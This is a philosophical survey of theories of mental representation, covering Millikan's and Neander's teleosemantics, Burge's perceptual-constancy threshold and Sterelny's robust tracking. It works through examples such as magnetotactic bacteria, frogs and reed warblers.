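Millikan starts from the mechanism that uses a state. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, for example, other beavers dive. The slap's content is the condition that had to hold in the past for diving to help beavers survive, which was danger nearby. A slap therefore represents danger at the place and time it occurs, even if most slaps are false alarms.

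In the bacterium, the magnetosome is the producer and whatever moves the cell is the consumer. Following the magnetic pull kept earlier bacteria alive only because it led them to oxygen-free water. *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007) quotes Millikan's recommendation to concentrate on the systems that react to the magnetosome. On this approach, the pull represents oxygen-free water in a certain direction, and the bar magnet makes that representation false. This is a clear error on Millikan's theory, but it may not be one on Dretske's.

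The frog's state gets its content in the same way. Its visual system is the producer, and its prey-catching mechanism is the consumer, whose function is to feed the frog. In the past, the mechanism performed that function when there was food where the frog snapped. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Millikan's theory therefore gives the state the content that there is frog food here now, which is false in the case of the pellet.

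Earlier frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from a meal, but Millikan's interpreters reply that these are present whether or not the frog is in the state, so they are not part of its content. Infected flies and flies with a crow nearby are a harder problem. Eating them did no frog any good, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of signalling something so specific only if it were sensitive to signs of infection or of crows, and it isn't. This answer makes content depend again on the producer's abilities, and a critic can ask why they don't also count against food as the content, since no frog can see nourishment. Millikan could reply that an insect's appearance carries information about food but not about infection.

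Karen Neander starts from the abilities of the system that produces the representation. She holds that a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, and natural selection could not have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition that no frog ever had. The content is therefore that something small, dark and moving is present. The state doesn't represent the light that reaches the frog's eye, because the system responded to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. On this account, the frog that snaps at a pellet has not misperceived it. Error is still possible, as when a brain-damaged frog tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

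Paul Pietroski invented a case that makes Millikan's theory look strange. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state and climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red. Millikan's implies that it represents a place free of snorf, though the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them that had a red flag in it. Millikan accepts this implication and distinguishes the property that causes a representation from the property it represents.

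Others have proposed that the frog represents small, dark, moving food (Nicholas Agar) or something like a fly (Manolo Martínez). Marc Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, reports a consensus that no proposal has convincingly solved the problem. If it is indeterminate whether the frog's state represents a fly, food or a moving speck, then "the frog thinks there is a fly" may not be true, even though the frog does represent something in its surroundings. Karl Bergman regards this indeterminacy as mild, rather like vagueness, and sees good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs.

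### From the hen's call to human belief

Millikan says that the bacterium represents oxygen-free water, but she does not say that it thinks. In "Biosemantics" (1989) she lists six differences between signals like the bacterium's and human beliefs. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, presents the list as her answer to what separates bacteria from people who use language.

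One difference between the magnetosome's pull and a human belief is that the pull represents a direction by having that direction, and a time and place by occurring then and there. People can represent Tuesday on a Friday, and they can store a belief long before they use it, as when someone believes for years that a shop closes at six before she needs to know it. The pull can't be stored for later use, because a pull an hour later would be about the water at that time.

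The bacterium also has no separate states for facts and goals. In her 1995 paper, Millikan explains this difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. If someone uses a grocery list to shop and the groceries in her bag don't match it, the mistake is in the bag. If she uses the same list as an inventory of the bag, the mistake is in the list. A belief is like the inventory, and a desire is like the shopping list.

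Millikan thinks that some signals both describe a situation and direct behavior. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come and eat. The call describes where food is, because it works only if food is there, and it is also a command, because its function is to bring the chicks. The chicks presumably don't form a belief about the food, combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do. The call leads straight to the action, as the magnetosome's pull does in the bacterium.

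Millikan argues that such a signal is more primitive than a belief or a desire, although it might seem to combine the two. A state that only describes the facts is useless until the animal combines it with one that sets a goal, and vice versa. An animal with separate beliefs and desires must therefore be capable of practical inference, which the chick does not need.

Another difference is that people use beliefs to infer further beliefs. This requires them to recognise when two representations concern the same thing, which Millikan counts as a separate difference. Someone who believes that Susan borrowed the umbrella and that Susan is at work can infer where the umbrella may be only by treating both beliefs as being about the same Susan. The last difference is negation. The bacterium can't represent that there is no safe water in some direction, and its states never contradict one another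 because its magnets can't pull in two directions at once.

These differences can be ranked only in part. Separate beliefs and desires require inference, and inference requires identifying, but an animal might store information without being able to negate it. There is evidence that a bee watching another bee's dance marks the position of nectar on an inner map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, Millikan still counts it as a pushmi-pullyu representation, even though it is stored. People have states from several levels. Millikan suggests that a person's intention to visit the dentist tomorrow is also a pushmi-pullyu representation, since it both directs her to go and describes her future, so that she can plan around the visit.

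### What comes in degrees

On Millikan's theory, the ladder measures sophistication. To represent at all, something needs only a producer and a consumer with the right functions, and a bacterium meets that condition as fully as a person does. The theory is therefore a threshold account of representation with a very low threshold. Above it, creatures differ in many ways, and Millikan doesn't say how many of the six abilities a creature needs before it has beliefs.

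Neander also treats only sophistication as a matter of degree. Her conditions for representation either hold of a sensory state or don't. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that her theory covers only low-level, nonconceptual cognition. It allows the frog to represent something small and dark, but it doesn't address whether the frog has beliefs.

David Papineau earlier explained the content of beliefs through desires, and he doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires had states with any determinate content. On that account, a desire for food has the function of getting food. The belief that moves a hungry person to open the fridge has the content that there is food in it, because that is what would make the action satisfy the desire. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), he analyses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in terms of what the hearers do,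 so that a call is true in the circumstances in which their response would help them survive. His general account now covers simple creatures too, with belief as a special case. Neither version makes representation a matter of degree.

Nicholas Shea comes closest to doing so. He requires a system to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes qualifies minimally. By that standard, a bacterium that responds only to a magnetic field would presumably fail. Like Bennett's demand for more than one mechanism, this condition raises the awkward question of whether a second sensor on the same switch can make such a difference. Some critics think the requirement is still too weak, and others think the line it draws doesn't matter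 for explanation. Even on Shea's account, robustness has degrees but representation begins at a particular point.

Teleosemantic theories can also exclude very sophisticated systems. Davidson imagined that an accidental collision of particles produces an exact replica of himself, known as Swampman. It talks as he did, and his friends notice no difference. But it has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on the standard theories its parts have no functions. At least at first, it has no beliefs and represents nothing, even though a bacterium represents the water. Millikan and Neander accept this and argue that intuitions about Swampman are no more reliable than the eighteenth-century impression that there could be water without H₂O. Bence Nanay instead ties function to what would now contribute to survival, so history is unnecessary.

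### Hormones, saliva and Fodor's paramecium

The more common complaint is that these theories count too many things as representations. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, simplifies the conditions. A state is a representation if a sender has the function of producing it in certain circumstances and a receiver has the function of bringing about some effect in response. The brain state that triggers a male stickleback's attack on red-bellied fish qualifies. But Kim Sterelny pointed out that saliva seems to qualify too, because the salivary glands produce it when food arrives and it prepares the digestive system. Peter Schulte's example is the hormone vasopressin. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus releases vasopressin, which causes the kidneys to take back more water. On the simplified conditions, vasopressin represents that the blood is too concentrated.

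Jerry Fodor proposed a much higher threshold in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), where he tied having mental representations to the ability to respond selectively to properties that figure in no law of nature. He believed that human thought consists of operations on mental representations, and critics had argued that if he allowed these to people, he would have no principled reason to deny them to single-celled animals, or even to paper clips. If a paramecium swims away from bright light, a law could connect the swimming with the light's intensity, so explaining it requires no mental representation. There are no laws about crumpled shirts, yet a person can notice one on the floor and comment on it. Fodor argued that the person detects properties that do figure in laws, such as shape and colour, and on that basis represents the thing as a crumpled shirt.

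The bacterium falls below this threshold because it responds to a magnetic field, which is a lawful property. The frog probably falls below it too, if it responds to size, darkness and movement. But someone who describes the frog as responding to flies might reach a different result, and Fodor's test gives us no way to choose between these descriptions. To choose, we would first have to know whether the frog represents the thing as a fly, which is what the test was meant to determine. One can also argue that any response to a shirt depends on patterns of light and contour, so a sufficiently complicated description in terms of lawful properties could always replace "crumpled shirt". Fodor could reply that such a description would have no natural end and would state no law. This defence is reasonable for people, but the test remains hard to apply to animals.

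Artiga thinks that no such threshold is necessary. Tree rings and smoke already fail the teleosemantic conditions, because they don't pass between a sender and a receiver that evolved to work together. He suggests further conditions that could exclude saliva. One is that the link between a signal and its effect must be somewhat arbitrary. Many different brain states could have linked the sight of red to the stickleback's attack, but saliva's connection with digestion is much less arbitrary. Another is that a signal must owe its usefulness to something other than itself, which distinguishes giving someone a signal that food is available from giving her food. Artiga accepts that vasopressin is a representation, and physiologists already describe hormones as chemical messengers. If some odd cases remain, he says, they should be weighed against what the theory explains elsewhere.

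This seems right. Admitting that a hormone represents something doesn't commit anyone to saying that it believes anything. But if kidneys receive representations as well as people, representation is much less useful for deciding who has beliefs. Other differences, such as those on Millikan's list, would have to distinguish believers.

### Does content explain the bacterium's behaviour?

Burge and Michael Rescorla object that ascribing a representation explains nothing in such a case. Biochemistry explains how the magnets turn the bacterium. Natural selection explains why the bacterium has them, and the bar magnet explains why it swims up and dies. Rescorla calls any further talk of truth or accuracy "an explanatory flourish". They conclude that we have no reason to think that there is a representation.

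Artiga replies that two explanations compete only if they are independent. A chemist can explain why a pond froze by mentioning only H₂O, but this doesn't show that the pond contains no water. If teleosemantics is true, being a representation is having a certain place in an arrangement of functions, so anyone who explains something by citing those functions has already cited the representation. The objection therefore assumes that teleosemantics is false. Artiga adds that representations must be useful in the central cases, but needn't give the best explanation in every case.

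Schulte (2019), in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, replies that the argument about competing explanations is not the real explanatory challenge, and that Artiga does not meet the real one. Artiga does show that a representation could be present even when an explanation omits it. But to have a reason to think that one is present, we need a pattern that the causal explanation misses.

Artiga's best candidate comes from Argentine ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to chemical cues. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on living pupae, workers took 90 per cent of the pupae to the refuse pile. Some other ants, bees and termites apparently recognise corpses by oleic acid or by touch. Artiga argues that if we say all these insects represent dead nestmates, we can group together behaviour that we would have to separate if we only listed the chemicals.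 The bacteria show a similar pattern. Those in the southern hemisphere have their magnets reversed, so they follow the field in the opposite direction from northern ones and still reach safe water.

In both cases, though, we could account for the unity of the behaviour equally well by saying that the mechanisms have the same function, to remove corpses or to reach oxygen-free water. Content more plausibly adds something in the honeybee's dance. The direction and length of the waggle run, one part of the dance, vary with the direction and distance of the nectar, and a single rule connects every possible dance with a place, including places no bee has visited. Rescorla thinks we can paraphrase even this in terms of reliable correlations and functions. But the paraphrase would have to include the rule, and would then supply most of what Millikan means by content. The bacterium's rule is only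 that safe water lies in the direction of the pull, so an explanation that omits it loses very little. On Millikan's theory the bacterium's state still has content, because the conditions for having content are the same in every case, even though the amount that content explains varies.

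## Seeing a constant size: perceptual constancy as the threshold

A disc 10 cm across at a distance of 2 m and a disc 5 cm across at 1 m both take up an angle of about 2.9 degrees at the eye, so they cast images of the same size on the retina. If the larger disc is moved to 1 m, its angle nearly doubles, to 5.7 degrees, but it doesn't look as if it has grown. Psychologists call this size constancy. Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that representation begins with abilities of this kind. If he is right, the bacterium with its magnets represents nothing, but the frog probably represents something.

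### From angle to size

If a disc faces the viewer, its width s depends on its distance d and the angle θ that it takes up:

s = 2d tan(θ/2)

A disc's visual angle alone does not determine its width. An angle of 2.9 degrees fits a 5 cm disc at 1 m, a 10 cm disc at 2 m and a 2 m disc at 40 m. A visual system can work out the width only if it also has some estimate of distance.

One source of that estimate is convergence, the inward turn of the eyes when they look at something near. If someone's eyes are 6 cm apart and the disc is straight ahead, their lines of sight meet at an angle of about 1.7 degrees when the disc is 2 m away and 3.4 degrees when it is 1 m away. The visual system can estimate d from the position of the eyes and combine it with θ to estimate the disc's size. As the 10 cm disc comes forward from 2 m to 1 m, both angles roughly double and the estimated size stays at 10 cm.

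An error about distance leads to an error about size. If the visual system treated the disc at 2 m as though it were at 1.5 m, the disc would look 7.5 cm wide. The Ames room exploits this. It looks rectangular through a peephole, but one back corner is much further away than the other, so a person standing there looks tiny.

Burge uses the term "formation principles" for the regularities that lead from stimulation to perception. He denies that the perceiver, or even the visual system, represents them, so seeing a disc doesn't require anyone to do trigonometry. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports him as saying that the visual system no more represents its principles than the solar system represents Kepler's laws.

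### Registration and representation

Burge calls the lower kind of state sensory registration. Such a state correlates with something, typically because that thing causes it, and the correlation serves a biological function. In *Origins of Perception* (2010), a lecture that Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese, Burge says that people who call every such correlation "representation" apply the word as literally to a plant's sensitivity to light, or a water pump's sensitivity to the level of liquid, as to perception. He doesn't object to the usage in itself but, as with the bacterium, he thinks it explains nothing further.

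Anyone can assign conditions of accuracy to almost anything, for example by saying that an animal's DNA represents its adult body more or less accurately, or that a planet's present position represents its normal path. For Burge, a state is a representation only if having such conditions is part of what makes it the kind of state it is. He looks to science to find out which states meet this requirement. A botanist can explain how a plant turns towards light without asking whether the plant got anything right. Vision scientists ask how a person comes to see a disc as 10 cm wide, given only the light reaching her eyes, and when she will see its width wrongly. They could hardly ask this without the notion of accuracy.

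Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge’s Defense of Perceptual Content*, illustrate this kind of explanation with Alan Gilchrist and colleagues' theory of how people see shades of grey. White paper in shadow and grey paper in sunlight can send the same amount of light to the eye. According to the theory, the visual system treats the surface that sends the most light as white and scales the others accordingly. The same rule explains both why people usually see the right shade and why a dark surface in a spotlight can look white when nothing brighter is in view.

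Burge then argues that biological function can't explain what accuracy is. Suppose an animal's predator detector goes off too often, and the extra running makes the animal stronger and more agile. The false alarms help it survive, but they are still inaccurate. Burge concludes that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's, which explain accuracy in terms of usefulness, confuse two different things.

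The overactive detector shows that a state can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Millikan can accept this, since a theory that derives content from past usefulness doesn't imply that every accurate signal is useful or every false one harmful. Burge needs the stronger claim that no history of usefulness could explain why a state counts as inaccurate, which the example makes more tempting but doesn't establish.

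Burge thinks biology helps determine which features of its surroundings an animal perceives, though the standard of accuracy is a separate matter. In *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke* (2014), he says that what the whole animal does to live, such as eating, helps set the framework within which its perceptual states represent one thing rather than another. He is certain that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. He also thinks perception is the most primitive kind of representation, so on his view states begin to be about things at the line between registration and perception.

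### Frogs, salmon and the human nose

By this standard, Burge counts frogs, fish and octopuses as perceivers, along with people (Springle 2019, *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*). A frog that snaps at an insect has to find the insect's direction and distance, and it does so without moving about to compare the stimulus at different places. Burge takes this ability as a reliable sign of perception. He doesn't count an amoeba's response to light or a paramecium's response to chemicals as perception.

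Burge also denies that the human sense of smell represents the world. His reason is empirical, according to Coliva (2012) in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*. The mixtures of chemicals that reach the nose shift constantly and have no definite form, so they don't seem stable enough to support a constancy. With taste, the mixture is already in the mouth. If someone smells coffee and concludes that there is a pot in the kitchen, her concepts connect the smell with the pot, which her nose alone does not do. Burge is classifying sensory systems, so he can say that a frog's eye represents the world and a human nose doesn't, even though the person has plenty of other states that represent.

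Salmon, which can cross thousands of miles of ocean and find the stream where they hatched, relying largely on smell, are a harder case. Burge says that their sense of smell merely mimics direction constancy, because no single olfactory state gives both the direction and the distance of anything. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this sets the standard by what vision does well. The salmon picks out the odour of its home stream from water whose chemistry keeps changing, remembers it for years and treats it as the sign of a stable place. That seems to meet Burge's general description of perception as a state about something beyond the stimulation. Some researchers also report constancies in other animals' sense of smell. If they are right, Burge could keep his criterion and count smell in salmon, and perhaps in humans, as perception. He would then have to say which kinds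 of stability count, and he could no longer exclude a sense because it lacks the constancies found in vision.

Liang (2015), in *Visual Perception and the Origin of Objectivity*, accepts the distinction between registration and representation but thinks Burge puts the start of representation in the wrong place. An animal looks at things in order to eat, flee or mate, and looking helps only if its brain combines what the animal sees with the state of its body, such as its temperature or its need for food. Liang cites neuroscientific work by Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp on structures low in the brain where the two kinds of information meet, and concludes that representation of the body is more basic than sight. The evidence suggests that sight would be of little use to an animal without information about its body. But a system that keeps the blood at the right concentration also carries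 information about the body, and Burge would call that registration. To move the threshold, Liang needs to show that accuracy helps explain some bodily states, and their importance for survival doesn't show this.

### Distance, direction and the fruit fly

Ganson and colleagues argue against the link between constancy and representation. Their first example is seeing how far away something is. This seems to be a clear case of perception, but its mechanisms, such as comparing the slightly different images in the two eyes, don't seem to be constancy mechanisms. Burge replies that there is distance constancy, since a viewer can see a red circle, a blue square and a rough black body as equally far away, although each stimulates the eyes differently.

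Burge's critics reply that psychologists don't call every sort of stability a constancy. Lightness constancy is a distinct achievement because the illumination and the surface both affect the light that reaches the eye, and the visual system has to separate their contributions. They find no comparable mixture for distance. If any stability counted, a drinker who can still taste the juniper in slightly diluted gin would have a constancy too, but Burge puts taste below the threshold.

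Convergence raises a further problem for Burge's view that perception has to overcome a shortage of information, as when one angle fits discs of many sizes. The positions of the two eyes, together with some geometry, fix the distance to the point where they are looking, at least up to about six metres. Burge answers that there might be no object at that point. His critics agree, but reply that convergence measures the distance to the point, and that the information about this distance is complete.

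Their argument seems to extend to the disc. Once convergence supplies d, the formula gives s without guesswork. Burge could point out that this still relies on assumptions, since the formula holds only if the disc faces the viewer, and a prism in front of the eyes would change their convergence without changing the disc's distance. But a thermostat also works only if the air at its sensor is like the air in the rest of the room. It is hard to see why the thermostat should be excluded if relying on such regularities is enough for representation, or why people represent the size of nearby discs if it isn't.

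Some constancies also seem to involve no representation by Burge's own standard. A fruit fly turns in the direction the scene moves. When it turns left, the image of a motionless scene sweeps to the right. If the fly treated this as real movement, it would turn back to the right, then left again, and keep turning back and forth. It can avoid this by using signals from its own motor commands. If the image has swept 10 degrees and the fly's own turn accounts for all 10, the scene has not moved. This is direction constancy, but it requires only subtraction. Burge says that similar cases involve computation without representation. He then has to deny that they are genuine constancies, and Ganson and colleagues complain that he gives no independent reason for doing so.

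Their last argument comes from Dretske. A rat that learns that white walls in a maze lead to food will start to follow them. It would stop if the walls no longer led to food, so what the sight of white indicates affects what the rat does. An animal with a rigid, inborn response to things 10 cm wide may have excellent size constancy, but it would respond in the same way even if the state that triggers the response came to indicate something else. They argue that the content of that state therefore explains nothing about the animal's behaviour.

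Burge can reasonably answer that he appeals to accuracy mainly to explain how an animal arrives at the right or wrong perceptual state from the stimulation it receives, and that this explanation is the same whether the animal's next movement is rigid or flexible. He also seems right to object that the relevant kinds of learning presuppose representation, because the rat must already see the walls as white before it can connect them with food. But his answer narrows what the content explains to the animal's seeing, so the content may explain nothing about the snap or the jump that follows.

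### How constant is seen size?

Springle doubts that vision aims at physical size. People's answers about a disc's size depend on whether experimenters ask how large an angle it takes up, how big it looks, or how big it really is. V. R. Carlson's 1977 review separated these instructions, which many earlier experiments had not clearly done. People who reported how big things looked often gave a size smaller than the real one, while those who reported how big things really were gave the right size or overestimated it.

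Egon Brunswik's ratio expresses such results on a scale. Suppose a viewer adjusts a disc at 1 m until it looks as big as the 10 cm disc at 2 m. She would set it at 5 cm if she matched only the angle, and at 10 cm if she had full constancy. If she sets it at 9 cm, the ratio is (9 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 0.8. So an ability that Burge uses to mark a threshold comes in degrees, and *Stability by Degrees* describes a long experimental tradition in which this is the normal finding. A threshold account can allow for this, since any constancy at all might be enough, but its defenders must then decide whether a ratio of 0.1 is poor constancy or none. Taylor thinks it is sometimes indeterminate whether a mental episode is perception, a possibility that "From thermostat to human in small steps: vagueness and the sorites argument" discusses.

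Other experiments suggest that seen space shrinks with distance. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand asked people to lay black cords on a white table so that the cords looked parallel. They set the far ends wider apart than the near ends, as if to make up for an apparent narrowing. Carl Granrud found that beyond about 3 m things look smaller with distance to both adults and children. He also found that children learn to reason about this effect between the ages of five and ten. Those who couldn't yet reason about it gave the same answer whether he asked how big a thing looked or how big it was. So adults' full constancy at long range may depend partly on judgement as well as sight.

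Springle concludes that the constancies are probably not abilities to get the objective world right, but the data don't support a conclusion this strong. When a 10 cm disc looks 9 cm wide, the viewer could be seeing its size slightly inaccurately, which Burge's account allows. Psychologists can measure how far perceived size falls short of real size whether or not the visual system has the function of representing size accurately, so their experiments don't settle whether it has that function.

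For that reason Springle also looks at what else vision might be for. Engineers have built surveillance systems in which a camera follows a suspect without any part of the system identifying what it is following. Researchers who study frogs' brains seldom describe a state as accurate, and more often ask whether the frog's response was appropriate. Springle proposes that perception gives instructions instead of descriptions. The frog's state would then mean something like "snap there", and it would be appropriate if snapping there would meet the frog's need. This resembles the directive half of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. On this view the frog still represents, but accuracy is no longer the mark of representation.

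Olin (2016) argues in *Burge on Perception and Sensation* that Burge has not secured the distinction between perception and mere sensation. Part of the difficulty is that something in the stimulation may also stay constant. A disc standing on a tiled floor spans the same number of tiles however far away it is. For colour, David Foster and Sérgio Nascimento showed in 1994 that ratios between the responses of light-sensitive cells could in principle support constancy of colour relations when the lighting changes. If a visual system simply responded to such a ratio, its response to a distant property would be stable, but only because it registered a more complicated pattern at the eye. Burge would still need to show that explaining how the system works requires an appeal to accuracy.

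### Constancy within a theory of function

Peter Schulte adopts Burge's constancy criterion but keeps teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two things such a theory has to explain: why a state has any content at all, and why it has the content it does. Constancy might help with both. In *Perceptual representations* (2015), Schulte uses it as part of an answer to the complaint that teleosemantic theories count too many things as representations. A hormone such as vasopressin presumably fails the constancy requirement, because nothing in its release corresponds to recognising one distant thing through different kinds of stimulation.

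A second question is why the frog's state is about the insect rather than the pattern of light on its retina. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) addresses this by adding constancy to a version of Neander's theory.

A visual system with size constancy enters the state for "10 cm" when the disc takes up 2.9 degrees of the visual field and the eyes converge at 1.7 degrees, and also when the disc takes up 5.7 degrees and the eyes converge at 3.4. These patterns of stimulation have little in common except that a disc of that size produced them, so the disc's size is a better candidate for the state's content than either pattern. The bacterium's magnets respond only to the local magnetic field, so variation in their stimulation never singles out safe water in the same way.

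A critic can still say that the state represents a long list of alternative stimulations: 2.9 degrees with 1.7, or 5.7 degrees with 3.4, and so on. Schulte excludes such lists by requiring the content to be a reasonably natural property. Justin Garson considers this requirement ad hoc. He thinks the main part of Schulte's solution narrows Dretske's 1986 proposal without giving a reason. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) defends the proposal against Garson. Some such restriction seems unavoidable, since every theory of content must make the content a disc's size rather than an endless list of stimulations. Constancy at least gives a reason to look for something those stimulations have in common.

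If Schulte's view works, it undermines part of Burge's argument. Burge holds that accuracy is a basic notion that function cannot explain. Schulte thinks one can describe how a constancy mechanism works, and what its function is, without mentioning accuracy, and then use the mechanism to explain what accuracy is. One could therefore accept the higher threshold, and agree that hormones and bacteria represent nothing, while rejecting Burge's reason for the threshold.

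### A camera that measures discs

Whether perceptual constancy can serve as the threshold for intentionality depends largely on what counts as a constancy. *Perceptual Constancy* gives the textbook definition, which requires only a stable response while the conditions of perception vary. Schulte (2021) argues in *The nature of perceptual constancies* that the standard definitions are not substantial enough to settle the dispute with Burge.

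A camera with a laser rangefinder would meet the textbook definition of perceptual constancy. It would find the disc's angle from the number of pixels the disc fills, measure the distance, apply the formula and display "10 cm". If someone carried the camera from 2 m to 1 m, the image would grow but the reading would stay the same. The camera could also go wrong. If a dusty pane of glass stood 1 m away and the disc was at 2 m, the laser might bounce off the glass, and the camera would then display "5 cm". One could say that the thermostat had responded correctly to its own sensor, but that is harder to say of the camera, because its reading doesn't correspond to any one quantity at the lens.

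Burge could exclude the camera with the laser by saying that it has all the information it needs, since it measures the distance and then only has to calculate. But the same may be true of a person who judges the size of a nearby disc by the convergence of their eyes. An engineer could also replace the laser with a program that estimates distance from a single image, using assumptions about the usual size of doors and slope of floors. This second camera would make more mistakes than the first, and it would seem odd if that made it a perceiver.

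Burge's conditions on sensory states in general give a better reason to exclude the camera. As Ganson and colleagues list them, a sensory state belongs to something capable of behaviour, depends on present stimulation and serves a biological function by discriminating among stimuli of a certain kind. The camera has no biological function and isn't capable of behaviour. Burge also holds that a perception is a state of the whole animal, which can use it to find food or avoid obstacles. These conditions exclude the camera without any appeal to constancy. For the constancy criterion to exclude it, Burge would have to add them to the criterion or say that only sensory states can have constancies in his sense.

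He would also have to explain why a device without biological functions can't represent accurately, if accuracy is not a matter of biological success. He would presumably reply that an animal's needs help determine what its states are about, whereas the camera's reading is about the disc only because its users want to measure discs. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher make a related objection to Burge himself. They argue that a constancy mechanism by itself represents only derivatively, so understanding how it works doesn't reveal what makes anything a representation in its own right. Their argument would apply to the mechanism in an eye as much as to the one in a camera.

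Suppose the engineer mounts the camera on a robot that gathers discs of a certain size and trades them for electricity. The camera's readings now guide the behaviour of the whole machine. Burge can still require a biological function, but this requirement starts to look arbitrary unless he can say what evolution provides that design and repeated use do not. He could instead accept that the robot perceives the size of discs. This would be a smaller concession than it may seem, because he doesn't think that perception has to be conscious or that it amounts to belief.

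### Accurate but not true

In *Reply to Block* (2014), Burge describes three levels of representation. The lowest contains perception and the short-term memory, anticipation and guidance of action that go with it. The second contains cognitive states that involve no concepts. An animal's inner map of its surroundings belongs here if it draws on perception but is not tied to any one sense. Concepts and propositions appear only at the third level, where the simplest states are beliefs based directly on perception. Burge thinks the deepest division among kinds of representation is between this level and the two below it.

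Perception and belief differ in structure. A perception of the disc has the form "that round thing". It picks out an object and, in doing so, attributes roundness to it, accurately or inaccurately. It isn't true or false, because it makes no separate statement about the object. A belief has the form "that thing is round", in which "is round" is used to state something about the thing rather than to help identify it. A believer can also use an attribute without applying it to anything in view, as when she thinks that cats are mammals. She can deny that something is round, or use the claim that it is round as a premise. Drawing conclusions requires something like "not" or "if", and these can't be perceived.

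So on Burge's account, "the frog's state is about the disc" can be literally true even when "the frog believes that the disc is 10 cm wide" is false. A test of size constancy can support the first statement, but supporting the second would require evidence that the frog can use what it sees in propositional inference. Burge criticises Davidson for demanding far too much intellect of anything that represents the physical world (discussed in "The dog under the tree: concepts and inference as the threshold"), but he doesn't claim that everything that perceives also believes.

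## Rats and jays: robust tracking and representing what is absent

A frog that sees where an insect is uses that information only to snap at it. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny asks how evolution could have led from states like the frog's to states that resemble beliefs. His answer depends on how many kinds of evidence can put an animal into a state, and how many kinds of behaviour that state can guide.

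### More cues and more uses

Sterelny calls the simplest arrangement a detection system, in which a single cue triggers a single response, as when a gust of air makes a cockroach run. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, gives the example of ants that recognise corpses by oleic acid. If an experimenter daubs a live nestmate with the acid, the ants will carry it out of the nest while it struggles. A person who took a sleeping man for dead would change her mind when he sat up, but the ants treat the nestmate as a corpse for as long as it smells of the acid, whatever it does. Saying that they believe it is dead therefore adds nothing to saying that they remove whatever smells that way.

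Detection systems need few resources, and they work well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where a simple cue reliably indicates what matters to the animal. In a translucent environment, the same cue can come from several things. Sterelny calls the environment hostile if other organisms cause the confusion. Some predators copy the flashes fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that respond. Parasitic beetles get food from ants by imitating the ants' chemical signals and begging gestures. An animal that relies on one cue is easy to exploit, because a deceiver has to copy only that cue.

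Several cues are harder to fake than one. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) lists what a warbler takes into account before rejecting an egg: its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether there has been a cuckoo near the nest. Sterelny calls this robust tracking. Size constancy also copes with changing stimulation, but the warbler combines different kinds of evidence, and seeing a cuckoo gives it no information about how the egg looks. Natural selection favours robust tracking only if better decisions are worth the extra resources, so Sterelny doesn't predict that every animal in a hostile environment will evolve it.

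The warbler still uses its evidence for only one decision, whether to reject the egg. Sterelny uses the term "response breadth" for an animal's ability to respond to the same thing in different ways. For example, an animal that has noticed a predator might flee, approach it or carry on more watchfully, depending partly on its own condition. As Spurrett explains the theory, an animal with both robust tracking and response breadth has decoupled representations, which track features of the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Sterelny calls true beliefs a "fuel for success" because the same information can help with many actions.

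Hostile environments explain why an animal would need many cues better than they explain why it would use the information in many ways. A warbler could keep getting better at recognising cuckoo eggs and use the information only to reject them. The blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) reports how Sterelny connects many cues with many uses. He allows that a single cue could in principle produce a decoupled representation, but thinks this is unlikely to evolve because single cues are too unreliable. Presumably an error matters more when many actions depend on the same state. The post also questions Sterelny's claim that decoupling is just a very wide range of responses, since an animal might use a long-term memory to make a simple choice between two options.

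Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, has a different objection to counting responses. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert. This behaviour fits one representation with three uses, but it also fits separate states for an eagle close by, an eagle at a middle distance and an eagle far away, each with its own fixed response. Sterelny answers that at least the representation of an eagle as such is not tied to one response. That is true only if the monkey has such a representation as well as the three specific ones, and we can't find that out by counting its responses.

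Papineau therefore proposes that a state is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour in combination with different motivational states. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree might lie in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry, so the effect of seeing the tree depends on which motive is active. But we would need to check that the same state is involved in both cases, since the animal might respond to the shadow when it is hot and to the fruit when it is hungry. Frogs seem to rely on separate states in this way, since damage to different parts of their visual system can separately disrupt catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from threats.

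### Thinking of a mouse that isn't there

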